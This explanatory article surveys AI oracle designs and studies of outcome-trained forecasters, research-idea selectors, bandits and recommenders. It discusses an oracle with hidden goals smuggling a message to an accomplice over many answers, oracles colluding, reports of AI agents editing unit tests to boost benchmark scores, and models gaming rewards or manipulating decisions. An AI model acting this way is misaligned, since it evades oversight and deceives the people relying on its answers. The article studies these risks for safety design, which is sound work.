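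For oracles with long answers, cousin_it suggested using only short prediction periods that never overlap, but pointed out that this would require worldwide coordination and that people would be tempted to cheat. Short episodes also help a single owner with a list, since the hostile AI would have to emerge and take control of the reward before the episode ended. This is much less likely in a week than in five years. But many useful questions, such as which research plan to fund, can't be scored after a week.

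### If the oracle wants something else

All these calculations assume that the oracle wants only the reward for the current episode. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the contest thread that training might not produce such an oracle.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, proposed subtracting the average loss of the other oracles from each oracle's own loss, so that the oracles could not all gain by cooperating. This is similar to Hudson's rule for competing forecasters. But Hubinger found a problem with using it in gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model according to how its loss changes when its answer changes. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the model's own answer, so it has no effect on training. For example, if x is the answer and y the outcome, the losses (x − y)² and (x − y)² − 3 both change at the rate 2(x − y) as x changes.

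Hubinger concluded that gradient descent doesn't distinguish between a model that optimizes for reward in one episode and a model that optimizes for reward across many. If the two give the same answers in training, they get the same scores and the same adjustments. They might behave differently only later, when giving up reward in one episode would bring more in another.

Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that training would usually produce an oracle that cares only about the current question. But they knew of no way to make this more likely, and no method at the time could guarantee it or test for it. They add that an oracle that tried to maximise its total accuracy over all questions would want people to ask it a rapid stream of easy ones, while an oracle that tried to minimise its total errors would want people to stop asking.

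If the worst entry on a list is tolerable, an oracle with the wrong goal can still do only limited damage with a single answer. The larger risk comes from asking the same oracle many questions. An oracle that picks from a thousand options every day for a year can convey about 3,640 bits, enough for a message of more than 770 letters. The owner would probably never notice a message hidden in a year of company names, but an accomplice or another AI could look for it. An owner who isn't sure of the oracle's goal therefore has to limit both the length of each list and the total number of bits the oracle sends.

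Some recent evidence suggests that trained systems pursue a score at the expense of the task. Marklund and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results. These reports don't establish that the agents wanted the score for its own sake, since they might have been following habits that earned high scores in training. An oracle limited to a list can't edit the tests itself, but it can still choose the option that people are most likely to score too highly.

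## How well do trained systems choose when outcomes set their reward?

No deployed system is known to follow the full oracle design, which has a list of options that people have checked for safety, a reward that depends on what happens after people read the answer, and no goals beyond the episode. Several kinds of system have some of these features.

| System | Chooses from a list | Outcomes set its reward | Its answer can change the outcome |
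|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters trained on past questions | Gives each listed outcome a probability | Yes | No |
| Models that compare research ideas | Yes, usually two ideas | In some studies | No |
| Models that choose experiments | In some studies | No, outcomes only grade the choices | Only by deciding which experiments people run |
| Recommendation systems | Yes, a catalogue | Yes, through clicks, viewing or purchases | Yes |

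### The oracle's task as a bandit problem

Machine-learning researchers call the oracle's basic task the contextual bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit," a nickname for a slot machine. In each round, a program receives information about the situation, called the context, then picks one option and receives a reward for that option only. For example, a website has a visitor's age and browsing history, shows one of several banners, and records whether the visitor clicks on it. It gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on a different banner. In the oracle's terms, the set of banners is the option list, the banner shown is the answer, and the round is an episode.

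Unlike an oracle, the usual bandit program is built to earn a high total reward over many rounds, so it sometimes tries an option just to learn about it. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6, while another gives either 0.3 every time or 0.8 every time, with equal probability. The second has an expected reward of 0.55, so the first is better for a single round. But over ten rounds, a program that tries the second option once and then keeps whichever gives more earns an average total of 0.55 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.85, compared with 6 for always taking the first.

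An oracle that cares only about the current episode would never make that trial, so its designers have to arrange the trials during training, as Armstrong did in his simulation.

### Forecasters trained on questions with known answers

Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow, so researchers use questions whose answers are already known but were settled after the model's training data ends. They train the model by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earned a high reward more likely.

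In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used outcomes to train a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters. The model read news headlines and gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Its reward was the quadratic score, which is minus the squared error of the forecast. They trained it on 10,000 real questions and, for their best version, another 100,000 computer-generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven answers from the trained model had a mean squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The market's prices had an error of 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

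A newer system also learns to look for evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search the news and forecast each event on several dates before it was settled. Each question had a fixed list of possible outcomes. After training on 1,028 events, the outcome the model rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time on 230 later events, up from 41.6% before training. Random guessing would have been correct 22.9% of the time. The crowd's forecasts were still better, typically giving the outcome that happened about one and a half times the probability the model gave it.

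To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's forecasts were much better. Using articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one also improved the forecasts of every model that read them, but only by about a quarter as much. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from judging the evidence better.

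Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a similar result for a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained it on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison. However, the training questions ran to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so the model may have learned something about the test period from later events. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by setting every test forecast after the last training question was settled.

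Two rewards that favour honesty can still differ in how well they work in training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) used the log score and limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. A wrong forecast at either limit receives a penalty of about 6.9, while the squared error on a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1. Mantic tried both and found training more stable with the squared error, possibly because it keeps the rewards within a narrow range.

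### How training can change the question

Even a good reward can produce dishonest forecasts if the training method distorts it. A common method called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues show that this division can change which forecast the training favours. With large groups, the probability it favours for an outcome is proportional to

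(true probability of the outcome) / (spread of the rewards when it happens)

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. A small change in the forecast changes the squared error four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it does if the event happens, so the rewards are also spread four times as widely. Dividing each outcome's probability by its relative spread gives 0.8/1 = 0.8 and 0.2/4 = 0.05, so the favoured forecast is 0.8/0.85, or 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the same calculation gives 98%. The model drifts towards certainty, although the reward itself is highest on average for a forecast of 80%.

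Turtel and colleagues found that with the division, 39.3% of forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. Without it, only 7.9% were within that range. Ye and colleagues found that removing the division improved the probabilities but hardly affected how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. The distortion may therefore matter little to an owner who asks only for the best option, but it would mislead one who relied on the probabilities.

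### Accurate forecasts of events they cannot change

Some AI forecasters now compete with the best humans. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a lead that was not statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Many of these bots are general language models with better research tools, so their success may not be due to training on outcomes.

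In the training studies, no answer could affect an outcome, because the event was over before the model saw the question. One question in Turtel and colleagues' study was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event that day. A model trained with standard GRPO gave this a probability of zero. If the forecast had been public beforehand, Trump could easily have made it wrong, but a model trained on past events gets no reward for considering that possibility.

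A forecasting system can have some influence when it is used live. The company FutureSearch bets real money on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% from June to September. Such bets can move the price, but we can't tell from a profit whether they affected the events themselves.

### Choosing between research ideas

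One of the main uses proposed for a low-bandwidth oracle is choosing which research to fund, and several studies test a similar choice. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had a model pick which of two AI research ideas had done better on a set of tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and gave it a tool for finding related work. The model then saw each of 1,585 new pairs twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times for its answer to count as correct. It scored 77%, while independent random guesses would have scored 25%.

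Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing, with five judging each of 45 pairs. The experts' majority view was correct for 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system for 29 (64.4%). Even using the judgements of whichever expert proved most accurate on each topic gave only 60%. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The experts spent only nine minutes on each judgement, much less than a funder would spend on an expensive project.

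*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests a reward closer to an oracle's. In one version of the training, a model with 8 billion parameters chose between two ideas and received +3 if its choice had done better and −3 if it had not, plus a smaller reward for the format of its answer. Models trained this way were correct on 69% to 73% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Training the small model by showing it the right answers worked better, at 77.1%. But on subjects outside language processing, the small models' scores fell to between 41% and 49%, about the same as GPT-5's 46%. A model that chooses well in one field may therefore not choose well from an owner's list of biology projects.

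The reward for format was meant to encourage the model to explain its reasoning, but one model learned to earn it without giving an explanation. When the researchers penalised short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences. An oracle that returns only its choice can't give a fake explanation, but its owner also has less to check.

Newer models can make useful predictions without training on the task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 269 changes to machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm in 82% of cases. This task may be easier than choosing among serious proposals, since the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse. All five models underestimated large effects, but this need not affect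 how they rank a list of options, because shrinking every prediction by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged. Under a simple statistical model, the change that Opus 5.5 ranked first would deliver about 70% of the best change's gain over the average change.

Bansal and colleagues also had two AI systems carry out the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly identical for 58 of them. So in this field, an oracle would seldom gain by picking an idea because of who would carry it out. It may gain more often in research that depends on volunteers or laboratory skill.

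In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 choose three experiments from a longer list of sixteen. They measured how far the best of its three fell short of the best on the list. Giving it the results of earlier experiments on the same system reduced this shortfall by an average of 58.2%, and giving it results from other systems reduced it by 52.2%. They did not compare it with human researchers.

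Grading these choices required a result for every candidate. The full set of 2,653 experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $430,000 at $2.50 an hour. A random comparator would avoid most of this expense.

### When the choice decides what happens next

In all of these comparisons, the model's choice did not affect the results each idea would produce. But in a series of experiments, each choice determines what the researcher learns before making the next. Wang and colleagues also tested such a series, with a limit of 24 experiments. Starting with records from the same system raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and records from other systems raised it by 11.6%.

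In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with human experts at planning such a series. They recruited 24 experts for eight research problems and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. A separate AI carried out every experiment without knowing whether a human or a model had proposed it. Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. The models weren't given a list of options, so the study doesn't test whether they would be equally good at choosing from one.

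The advantage seemed to depend partly on a clear reward. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, so that the model had to infer what counted as success, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, but it suggests that an oracle may choose less well if its owner doesn't state the reward.

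A system that learns from its own choices can also settle on a false belief, because those choices keep producing data that support it. Li, Luo and Zhang show this for a bandit program in *Self-fulfilling Bandits* and call it self-fulfilling bias.

Their numerical example can be told as a story about a website with two banners. The old banner is worth 1 per visitor. The new one is worth a × v, where v is a characteristic of the visitor between 0 and 1, and the program has to learn a. It shows the new banner only when it expects more than 1 from it, which means when v is above 1/a. A hidden factor, such as the public mood, affects both who visits and how they respond, and so distorts the data. The true value of a is 15, but the program can settle on other values:

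| Program's estimate of a | Who sees the new banner | Estimate their responses imply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Visitors with v above 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | Visitors with v above 0.2 | 5 |
| 10 | Visitors with v above 0.1 | 10 |

In 500 simulated runs, most programs ended with an estimate near 2 or 10. Each program's data confirmed its estimate, so more of the same data would not have corrected it. The visitors' tastes never changed. Each program affected only which visitors it learned about, and this did not require a motive.

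Showing the banners at random would remove the self-fulfilling part of the error, but the estimate would still be 17 because of the hidden factor. Li and colleagues reach 15 by starting with random choices and also using an instrumental variable, which is related to v but not to the hidden factor. A random comparator would similarly give an oracle's designers results for options the oracle would not have chosen, but it wouldn't correct every distortion in those results.

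Trained systems can also learn to influence a decision to get a better score. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, several programs took turns revising forecasts about two urns, and the forecasts determined which urn was opened. When the urn with the better forecast was always opened, the programs began to make manipulative reports. When the choice was partly random and the rewards were scaled to match, they quickly learned to report accurately. Hudson's networks learned to steer decisions similarly. But the simulated manipulation often did surprisingly little harm, and the decisions were frequently still good.

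### Recommendations and their effects

Recommendation systems pick from a catalogue and are scored on what people do after seeing the pick. Li and colleagues give Netflix's films and Amazon's products as examples, though their evidence comes from theory and simulation. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether a system predicted people's behaviour well or strongly influenced it.

Suppose 20% of viewers would watch film A without a recommendation and 25% would with one. For film B, the figures are 2% and 15%. A system rewarded for views recommends A, although recommending B would add 13 viewers per hundred, compared with 5 for A. The company can measure these gains by withholding recommendations from some viewers at random, much as an erasure hides an oracle's answer.

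The length of the episode also matters here. Suppose 20% of viewers would start a ten-part series if the system recommended it, and all of them would finish it within a month. If the reward counts views over one evening, when viewers watch one part, the series earns 0.2 views per viewer and film A earns 0.25. If it counts views over the month, the series earns 2. The longer episode rewards the system for getting viewers into a habit, which may be what the company wants but not what viewers would choose.

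### From predicting events to predicting effects

To choose an action well, a system must predict what the action would cause, and it may do this poorly even if it is accurate on ordinary forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But the AIs of about a year earlier did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, which are about what will follow if something else happens. Experts at the institute thought current systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

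Even a correct conditional forecast can be bad advice. If a weak economy makes voters turn to the opposition, an opposition victory may predict a weak economy the following year without causing it. To choose a policy, an oracle's owner needs to know the effect of the choice itself.

The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study this difference. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with an election. The same method could test an oracle's influence by replaying a game once with players who read its answer and once with players who don't.
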